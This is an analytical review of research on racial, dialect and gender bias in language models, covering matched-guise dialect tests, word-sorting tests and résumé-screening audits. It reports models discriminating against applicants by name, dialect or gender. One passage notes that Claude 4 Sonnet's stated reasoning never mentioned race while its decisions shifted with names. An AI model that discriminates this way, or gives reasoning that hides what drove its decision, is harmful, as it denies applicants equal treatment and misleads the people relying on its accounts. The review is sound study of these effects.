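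| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

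GPT-4's two lists could hardly be more different. GPT-2, which had no post-training, was negative either way.

Hofmann and colleagues say that the models' dialect lists agree most closely with the human stereotypes of 1933, and that the models' associations are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans "ever experimentally recorded". The first claim holds for the four models they could test. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 0.47 against the 1933 answers and 0.23 against those of 2012, on a scale where chance is about 0.16 and perfect agreement is 1. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release all the probabilities, but GPT-4's top five adjectives include two from the 2012 list and only one from the 1933 list.

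The second claim, that the models' bias is stronger than any recorded in people, compares answers to different questions. The psychologists asked people openly about a named group, and people may have held back. The models' dialect scores come from an indirect test of which adjectives become more likely when the dialect changes, not which ones best describe the speaker. A fair comparison would give people the same tweets and the same 37 adjectives, which nobody did in the 1930s. People do react badly to the dialect in similar experiments. In one from 2022, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. So the models are biased in the same direction as people, but it's much less clear that their bias is stronger.

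A list of ugly words can also make the shift seem larger than it is. In GPT-3.5, switching to African American English raised the 1933 adjectives by 0.187 more than the other adjectives on the logarithmic scale above, so their probability rose by roughly a fifth relative to the rest.

To measure the effect of post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2, very unfavorable, to 2, very favorable. When the prompt named race, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect differed, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

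Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but tended to stereotype its speakers more. The increase in stereotyping was clear in RoBERTa and T5, but the largest GPT-2 stereotyped about as much as the smallest.

### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The occupations most strongly associated with African American English included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian. The least associated included psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige. This result comes almost entirely from the older models. In GPT-3.5 the association accounted for 2 percent and was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 again did not provide enough probabilities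 to test.

The court experiments included GPT-4. In the first, the prompt described a person accused of a crime and quoted one of the tweets as that person's words, and the model continued it with "acquitted" or "convicted". In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. These are the percentages of convictions and death sentences for African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE).

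| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

Across all the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for African American English and 62.1 percent for Standardized American English. The death sentence rates were 27.7 and 22.8 percent, respectively.

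Each "verdict" was whichever of two words had the higher probability, after an adjustment for how likely each word was without a tweet, so a small shift in probability could flip it. The tweets had nothing to do with a crime. The experiment is good evidence that dialect pushes models towards harsher words about a defendant, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would recommend conviction after reading a case file.

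### Race, dialect or just informal writing?

Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls to test whether the models were reacting to informal or nonstandard writing, whoever wrote it. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) describes these controls most fully. The controls used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

The first comparison used translations of the same stories into three dialects. Averaged across models, African American English evoked the 1933 stereotypes with a strength of 0.029, Appalachian English with 0.015, and Indian English with 0.006, which was indistinguishable from zero. Results varied somewhat by model. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, not far below African American English at 0.053.

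The researchers then garbled the standard tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words. The garbled tweets scored 0.048, against 0.097 for African American English, even though they were much harder for the models to process. If deviation from standard English alone caused the stereotyping, the garbled tweets, which deviated more, should have scored higher. "He am going", an invented error that no dialect uses, evoked no stereotype. "Finna", a word for the immediate future in African American English, evoked about twice as much stereotyping as the related Southern phrase "fixin to".

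These controls make it unlikely that the whole effect is a reaction to nonstandard text. But Appalachian English and random garbling each produced about half the effect. Hofmann and colleagues reply that the two dialects share features such as "ain't", and that random deletions sometimes imitate African American English by removing an "is". That may explain some of the overlap, but it also means that a model can respond to these features when the writer is white.

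None of the controls used informal Standardized American English with slang, dropped letters and loose punctuation, which is the most obvious alternative. The translated tweets were often tidier than the originals. In one, the translator added commas and full stops and mistook "finna" for "finally". In another, the n-word became "a guy", so the pair differs by a racial word as well as by grammar.

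The unpaired tweets are a partial substitute, because the standard English ones were also real tweets, including swearing and "lol". If the models were only reacting to untidy writing, the gaps should have been smaller with these tweets. The conviction gap did shrink, from 8.5 percentage points with paired tweets to 2.7 with unpaired ones. But the gap in death sentences grew from 3.0 points to 8.5, and the gap in how often models gave a speaker a low IQ grew from 4.7 to 10.8. This is evidence against the untidiness explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the unpaired tweets also differ in topic.

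Bui and colleagues also found dialect bias where race plays no obvious part. In their study, language models attached more negative traits to some German dialects than to Standard German. Models have probably learned a general bias against nonstandard speech and a further bias specific to African American English.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The dialect effect also appears in much newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both dialects, keeping the content identical, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. These are the average changes in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

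| Question | Change, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest changes are the weakest evidence of racism. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis for calling the dialect unprofessional, which is true of its grammar. But "professional" describes a social convention, and a model could report that convention accurately without being biased against the speaker. The drops in hireability and intelligence are harder to excuse, but they are smaller. Törnberg also did not include informal Standardized American English as a control, so these models may be reacting to informal writing in general rather than to the dialect.

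When Törnberg signaled race with a first name instead of dialect, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Other judgments of Black names leaned slightly towards stereotypes. For instance, 18 models rated people with these names as more aggressive, by an average of 1.2 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for, since auditors are more likely to compare names such as Emily and Lakisha than to compare dialects.

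*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 paired tweets. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and all three gave the standard versions better scores on nearly every one. The gaps were largest for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, and smallest for being determined. Articulateness is partly a matter of style, so a reaction to language explains this pattern at least as well as the old stereotype of laziness does.

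The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet at once. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52 percent. This matters for employers because software that ranks applicants compares them with one another, while most audits of dialect bias have presented one text at a time. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training LLaMA to give both versions the same scores. The training reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but it was unreliable when the model was given both together.

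The other half of the 2024 finding, that models are positive about race when it is named openly, has held up less well. In Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in made the gaps larger. They say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, but their test named a dialect rather than a race. *Aligning to What?* (2025) is a closer match to the 2024 study because it used matched guise probing and also named race directly. Even when race was named, every model it covers had unfavorable associations with African Americans. A model that passes one direct test may therefore fail another that is worded differently.

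### Does "covert racism" fit?

Sociologists use "covert racism" for the prejudice of people who avoid racial language, and may claim not to see race, but still hold negative beliefs about Black people. Hofmann and colleagues think that language models reproduce this pattern, and GPT-4's outputs resemble it closely.

In the term "covert racism," the word "covert" is less justified than "racism." In matched guise probing, the researchers, not the model, hide the speaker's race. The preprint claims that feedback training teaches models to "superficially conceal" their racism, which the version in *Nature* changes to "superficially obscuring" it, a slight improvement. Training changed the models' answers about named groups but not their associations with dialect. The results would be the same if developers had trained the model on one kind of question and overlooked the other, without the model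 hiding anything.

"Racism" is easier to defend as a name. People can identify speakers of African American English as Black more often than chance, so the dialect is a proxy for race, and a model that rates it lower will mostly harm Black people. The 1933 adjectives are racial stereotypes, and African American English evokes them more strongly than other nonstandard text does. But the controls also show that much of the response isn't specific to this dialect. "Dialect bias" is the safer name for what the tests measured. It also identifies what developers have to fix, since making a model fair to applicants named Lakisha won't help an applicant who writes "I been working there".

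### Sorting words by prompt

Bai and colleagues used a different indirect method and tested far more stereotypes. They tested eight models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four based on Llama) for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Their first test imitates the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with an ordinary prompt. They gave the model two group words and a shuffled list of other words, and instructed it to write one of the group words after each item.

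The score adds two proportions and subtracts 1. In an example with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences or mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means every assignment fits the stereotype, and −1 means every assignment reverses it.

The models showed a stereotype on 19 of the 21 topics, and the results were strongest for race. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", a score of 1. When Bai and colleagues used African and European names instead, the bias was smaller, and there was none for Asian or Hispanic names. The results with names are better evidence about race, because "black" and "white" are also colors, and English uses "black" for many gloomy things unrelated to people.

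In the second test, the model has to make a decision. In one version, it invents profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommends who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. It also tended to suggest Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. Judging from the reported test statistic, about 61 percent of decisions across all models and topics went against the marginalized group, where 50 percent would be neutral. This bias is clear but milder than the most quoted examples suggest.

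Here too, GPT-4's answers were less biased when Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no, rather than asking it to compare people. For example, it nearly always agreed that a female student should study science. The bias appeared mainly when a man was available to take the science place. Bai and colleagues suggest that feedback training may contribute, since it relies on people choosing between pairs of answers, but they did not test this.

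GPT-4's association score, which measures how stereotypically it sorts words, predicted its discriminatory decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 (fully stereotyped) as at a score of 0 (neutral). If a score of 0 meant a 50 percent probability of discrimination, a score of 1 would mean about 73 percent. The association test also predicted decisions better than a measure based on OpenAI's word embeddings did.

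The correlation between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bai and colleagues put both tasks into one prompt. GPT-4's sorted word list was therefore already in the text when it made the decision. A language model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text, and this alone could produce a correlation. The two tasks also share much of their content. One decision prompt asks which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which "joyful", which is almost the same task as sorting words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the result carries over to real decisions. A better test would measure associations in one session and realistic decisions in another.

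### What "implicit" can mean for a language model

The IAT looks for implicit bias in people by giving them little time to edit their answers. But when a prompt tells a language model to choose and it writes "black" next to "awful", the model is under no time pressure, and its answer is as explicit as any other text it produces.

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with human IAT scores. They use "implicit" only to mean that the measurement is indirect, and they add that it shows nothing about conscious or unconscious states in models or in people. The word is harmless when defined this way, but most readers will assume the psychological meaning, so "indirectly measured bias" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

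A failure of self-assessment might justify using the stronger word for a model. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none, much like a person who is unaware of a prejudice. But GPT-4 was judging text, and it might have missed the same bias in another model's text, so the result can be explained without a failure of introspection.

Deliberation is a more promising basis for defining "implicit" bias in models, because researchers can switch it on and off. In Apsel and Jones's experiments, Claude stereotyped far less when it reasoned step by step, so "implicit" could describe associations that appear in its quick answers and weaken with reasoning. The word would not describe Gemini's or Llama's stereotyping well, because reasoning hardly changed it.

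### Where human and model associations differ

Abramski and colleagues claim to have found a difference in structure between human and model biases, which would make the debate about names easier to settle. They compared networks of free associations from people and models by tracing the chains of words that connect one concept to another. In the human network, the path from "feminine" to "forceful" ran through more negative words than positive ones, while the path from "masculine" to "compassionate" ran through more positive ones. They took this as a sign that people judge a forceful woman more harshly than a compassionate man. They conclude that human biases often carry an evaluation, while model biases are "largely structural and probabilistic".

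The study's results don't support this idea. They show the same imbalance in Haiku, the only model whose paths the study reports, and Haiku's network includes words such as "bitchy" and "pushy". The study did find that human paths between mismatched concepts often passed through words about sex, while Haiku's did not. This difference may arise simply because the human network had almost five times as many connections as Haiku's and so offered many more routes.

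Abramski and colleagues have better but uneven evidence for "counter-biases", model biases that run against the human ones. The human network linked trust more with Democrats, while all three models linked it more with Republicans. But this result depends on how the numbers are scaled. Under another standard scaling, each network linked every emotion, including both joy and sadness, more strongly with one party than the other. The researchers rejected that scaling because its results made little psychological sense. That is understandable, but it means their expectations about human emotions helped select the result.

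The findings about sexual orientation are better supported, because two independent methods agree on the direction. The human network showed almost no difference between "straight", "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual". All three models showed one, often in favor of gay and lesbian people, which they could not have copied from the people in the comparison. Bai and colleagues used different models and a different method and found the same tendency, both in word sorting and in decisions, where the models favored gay candidates. Overcorrection by developers is only a guess at the cause, since neither group of researchers had access to the training process.

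## Résumé screening by language models, where the bias changed direction

In field experiments, American employers respond more often to applicants with distinctively white names than to otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names. A language model from 2023 had the same bias when researchers had it screen résumés. Most models released since then have no racial gap or slightly favor Black names, and most of them also favor women over men. Researchers disagree about what caused the change, and several audits of other systems still find gaps in the same direction as in the field experiments.

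### Fourteen models, one word per candidate

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest comparison across model generations. The researchers copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on large US employers, but replaced the recruiters with language models. They made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,007 advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Only their first and last names differed, and these came from the lists of distinctively Black and white names that economists had used to test human employers. Dropping incomplete records left 24,024 pairs.

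The researchers presented each candidate to the model separately. They told it to act as a hiring manager and gave it the candidate's profile and the advertisement's firm, job title, location and date. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family. To test for gender bias, they compared 48,048 pairs of candidates, each a man and a woman with names associated with the same race.

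The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favored white names or men.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race audit (%) | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
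| Grok-4.1-fast | 58 | −0.40 | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, is the only model that clearly favored white names and the only one that clearly favored men. Nine of the other thirteen favored Black names by a statistically significant margin. For two of those nine, Gemini and Grok, the gap is no longer significant after a correction for running fourteen tests, since each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result appears significant by chance. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender data favored women.

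### McNemar's test

In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so neither group was favored. Pairs with different answers are called discordant pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of them. The white-named candidate got the "yes" in 953 of these, and the Black-named candidate got it in 443. The gap is the difference, 510, divided by the total of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

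Statisticians use McNemar's test to calculate how surprising such a split would be if names made no difference. In that case each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 would go each way. With b and c standing for the two counts, the formula is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. The difference is 510, so the top of the fraction is 509², or 259,081. Dividing by 1,396 gives about 185.6. Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and 185.6 is far too large for luck to be a serious explanation. It corresponds to getting 953 heads in 1,396 coin tosses, more than 13 standard deviations above the expected number.

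The test assumes the pairs are independent, but four pairs that share an advertisement aren't quite. Gao and colleagues therefore drew random samples of whole advertisements 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the finding holds.

A race gap near zero doesn't show that a model ignores names. Claude 3 Haiku has no significant race gap, yet it gave different answers in 2,282 pairs of candidates who were identical except for the name. Only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 1,099 of these pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 1,183, so the differences almost cancel out. Because the model answered "yes" to only about a quarter of candidates, roughly one in five of its "yes" answers went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart got a "no".

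### How much one old model can prove

The claim that bias changed direction between generations depends on a single earlier model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which approved 91 percent of candidates. Black names lowered its approval rate by 2.12 percentage points, close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. But the employers contacted far fewer applicants, so a Black name cut the chance of a response by nearly a tenth, while it cut the chance of approval by GPT-3.5-turbo by a little over 2 percent.

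Another audit of the same model found the opposite gender bias. Jiafu An and colleagues, who summarize their work in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, had models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés instead of answering yes or no. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men lower, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding on race. But it scored women higher, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it preferred men. So the older model's gender bias depended on how the researchers asked the question, and its "reversal" in later models may partly be an effect of the prompt.

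In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13 percent of candidates in the race audit and 45 percent in the gender audit, although the postings and the prompt were the same. They don't explain the difference. Something other than the candidates must have changed, so the results for that model deserve little weight.

The newer results are better supported, since thirteen models from eight developers all have a race gap in the same direction. But most of these gaps are small, and the test was unlike real screening. The models had no description of the job's duties and could not reason before answering. Many were also the smaller, cheaper versions that developers sell alongside their best models.

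### Did post-training turn the bias around?

Gao and colleagues hypothesize that early models reproduced pro-white patterns in their original training text and that post-training later pushed models towards favoring minority names. They can't test this with their data, because models from 2023 and 2026 differ in almost every way.

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this for ten pairs of models. The pre-trained version in each pair had only learned to predict text. The researchers covered 177 occupations and had each model choose between two candidates 70,800 times. They stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in the résumé, so names played no part. They then used a statistical model to separate the weight the models gave to each of these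 characteristics from the weight they gave to skills, education and experience.

Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent and that of women by 396 percent. The reported changes imply that being Black raised a candidate's odds of selection by about 2 percent in the pre-trained versions and by about 10 percent after post-training. This is strong evidence that post-training enlarges the gap. It is also evidence against the other half of the hypothesis, that post-training reversed a pro-white bias, because the pre-trained versions already leaned slightly towards Black candidates.

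Post-training increased the weight of race fivefold, but much of that increase came with a general improvement at the task. The pre-trained models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications, so no characteristic could have had much weight. Post-training also raised the weights on the various qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to qualifications, the weight of race therefore grew by between an eighth and a half.

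The results for disability are harder to explain by developers protecting disadvantaged groups. Post-trained models selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others, and post-training had widened this gap. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. In the safety portion of its post-training examples, text advocating equality for disabled people was 34 percent rarer than similar text about gender and 40 percent rarer than similar text about race. This is consistent with the models' selections, but it is a correlation across three groups in one model family, and nobody tested it by removing the text and retraining the model.

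### Realistic advertisements bring out larger gaps

An employer worried about bias might tell the model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that such instructions reduced gaps to nearly zero when models judged real information technology résumés with changed names. They tried four versions of the instruction, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

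The protection failed when the researchers made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. When the text came from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percent in interview rates. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percent. Gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 percent, and gaps for some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15 percent. Wherever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

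The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about wanting people from all backgrounds, such as those on Meta's page, and ran the test again. This suggests that the models were not just responding to those phrases. Karvonen and Marks did not find out what else in the company descriptions caused the effect.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading the reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the name, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

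These results suggest that the small gaps Gao and colleagues found with a bare prompt may underestimate the gaps in real screening. But Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job descriptions, which most real screening includes. The gaps they found varied greatly with the company and the wording, so the direction of the bias is more dependable than any particular figure.

### A direction for race inside the model

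Because instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. These lists, called activations, are vectors, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a particular direction in the space of these vectors.

To find a direction for race, the researchers fed each model artificial decision scenarios about people with Black or white identities. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each entry of the difference by how much that entry normally varies, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. They repeated these steps with men and women to find a direction for gender.

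Next they calculated b, the halfway point between the two groups' average positions along u. During résumé screening, they changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose that texts about white people average 6 on this scale and texts about Black people average 2, so that b is 4. If a résumé with the name Emily has an activation at 5, the formula subtracts 1. If the same résumé with the name Lakisha is at 1.5, the formula adds 2.5. Both end up at 4, and the parts of the activation at right angles to u don't change.

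The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percent and always to below 2.5 percent. It lowered the models' scores on a broad test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from some résumés and added membership in a college alumni network. Some candidates belonged to the network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others to that of Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly white. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit shrank this gap too, although the researchers had derived the race direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

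The admissions program at St George's looked only at surnames and birthplaces, so its penalty could never have spread to a student society. These language models, by contrast, contain some internal quantity that Black names and historically Black colleges share, and changing it changes their decisions. It's reasonable to say that the models represent race, or at least a set of things associated with it. The method can't separate the two, because anything that differs on average between the two sets of texts becomes part of u, including social class if the models associate it with the names.

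A representation of race is also different from an attitude about race. Someone who knows which colleges are historically Black has such a representation, and we would not call that person prejudiced for it. The edit worked because the models were using the representation to make decisions that should not depend on race.

### Audits with gaps in the familiar direction

Chatbots are one kind of screening tool. An employer with thousands of applications may first use another, a retrieval model, which turns each document into a vector, much as a word embedding does for a word, and ranks résumés by how close they lie to the job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited these models by putting different names on the same résumés. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1 percent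 of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst. The models never preferred them to white men, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*.

These percentages are shares of statistical comparisons, so they measure how consistent the bias was, not how many applicants it would affect. The most likely reason retrieval models differ from chatbots is their training. Developers train retrieval models to place matching documents close together, and have less reason to train them to give acceptable answers about social groups. Retrieval models may also be affected by how rare a name is, as word embeddings are. An employer could well use a retrieval model that drops Black applicants from the shortlist, then a chatbot that slightly favors those who remain. The chatbot's bias would not help the applicants who had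 already been dropped.

An average gender gap near zero can hide two opposite biases. In a study published in November 2026, Kenza Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan had language models write résumés and then judge them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned each candidate's gender. The average difference in screening scores between men and women was close to zero.

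The direction of the bias varied by occupation. Where women hold under 10 percent of the jobs, female candidates scored about 2.7 percent lower than men. Where they hold over 80 percent, female candidates had an advantage of about the same size, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026). Small differences in score can matter a good deal when an employer only looks at candidates above a cutoff. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

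The bias entered both when the models wrote résumés and when they scored them. The résumés they wrote for women put more emphasis on friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program still correctly identified from the wording whether a résumé was written for a man or a woman 81 percent of the time. The models also gave different scores to the same document when only the stated gender changed. Deleting the name from a résumé that a chatbot wrote would therefore remove only part of the bias.

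In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says the models mirror the labor market by penalizing each sex in occupations where it is already a minority. Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and it probably does explain some of the contradictions. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found the same split by occupation when they tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements. But most of those models favored men overall, especially for better-paid jobs, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study women's advantage grew with pay. The mix of occupations alone can't explain such different results, so the models and prompts must matter too.

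The Bocconi pattern follows the share of women in each occupation, as the gender stereotypes in word embeddings do, and is the closest thing to those stereotypes in recent chatbots. It is not a reversal of sexism, and the average does not show that the models are neutral.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found a more uniform preference. Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names to keep the qualifications balanced. Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds* reports that the models picked the woman in 56.9 percent of more than 30,000 decisions, and that every model picked the woman more often.

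Most of the models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. This learned bias involves no social group, but it could still disadvantage one. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, candidates with surnames late in the alphabet will lose out, and some ethnic groups have more such surnames than others. Auditors also have to vary the order, because if the woman always came first, they would mistake a preference for the first candidate for a preference for women.

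In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people*, the preference for women almost disappeared when models judged résumés one at a time instead of side by side. Bai and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues had also found stronger biases when models compared people directly, although those biases were against women and against African American English. Direct comparison seems to amplify whatever bias a model has.

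Given how much the results vary, some audits that found no bias may have been unable to detect it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticizes studies because they tend to test a single condition and rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. A simple check would be to include pairs of candidates who differ slightly in experience. If the method can't detect that difference, its failure to find a racial gap is weak evidence that none exists.

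### What a name signals besides race

Someone who sees the name Lakisha may infer lower social class as well as race. The name may also suggest that the applicant was born in the 1970s, because names go in and out of fashion. In Europe, a name such as Mohammed often suggests a family history of migration, which may lead an employer to doubt the applicant's language skills or right to work. Some employers dislike a name for one of these reasons and some for another, but a paired test that varies only the name cannot distinguish between these reasons.

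The studies here address some of these problems. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same stated age. Wang and colleagues stated race directly and included a declaration that the candidate had the right to work. Class is harder to control for, but it doesn't easily explain a gap in favor of Black names. If models inferred that Lakisha was poor and scored her lower for it, she would do worse than Emily. Class could explain the gap only if the models favored people from poorer backgrounds, which none of these studies tested. An auditor could test this by comparing Black names common in rich families with Black names common in poor ones.

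Class more plausibly explains the gaps that favor white names, including GPT-3.5-turbo's. Retrieval models may be responding to class, race, how rare a name is, or a mixture of these. For these systems, "bias against Black-associated names" is more accurate than "racial bias". The harm to Black applicants with those names is the same whichever explanation is right.

The stronger label fits the newer chatbots better, because they show the same preference in response to Black names, stated race and membership of a Black college network, which have little in common apart from race. Still, "racial bias in favor of Black people" would be a misleading summary. The recent models that Törnberg tested slightly favored Black names but rated writers of African American English as much less hireable, so an applicant named Jamal who writes in that dialect may lose far more from his writing than he gains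 from his name.

Signals of gender are less ambiguous, but the choice of signal can affect the results. When the Bocconi researchers signaled gender with a name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for women.

### Prejudice, overcorrection or neither

The reversed gap is better described as discrimination against white people and men than as prejudice. A paired test shows that the name or label caused the decision, so a white candidate who loses an interview this way has lost it because of race. Gao and colleagues rightly say that a screener that favors one group fails the requirement of equal treatment, whichever group it favors. But nothing in these audits indicates a low opinion of white applicants. The evidence for a favorable attitude toward Black applicants is also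 weak, given how the models respond to their dialect.

A more plausible explanation is "overcorrection", the idea that developers trained models to avoid racism and sexism and went too far. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry and described "reverse gender hiring bias and overdebiasing". The comparison of models before and after post-training supports this explanation, as does the large amount of text about equality in Olmo 3's training data. Models also overshoot easily. According to SMC España, when the Bocconi researchers told models to favor women, women's scores rose by more than 20 percent, many times the original gap.

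Wang and colleagues' pre-trained models had no pro-white or pro-male bias on average, so they had no such average bias to overcorrect. Human employers don't show a clear pro-male bias either. In the large review of hiring experiments that Wang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, women received about 4 percent more positive responses than men. A model that favors women by 13 percent exaggerates that pattern rather than reversing it. Asked about the preference for women, Rozado told Newsweek that "the exact source of the behavior is currently unclear".

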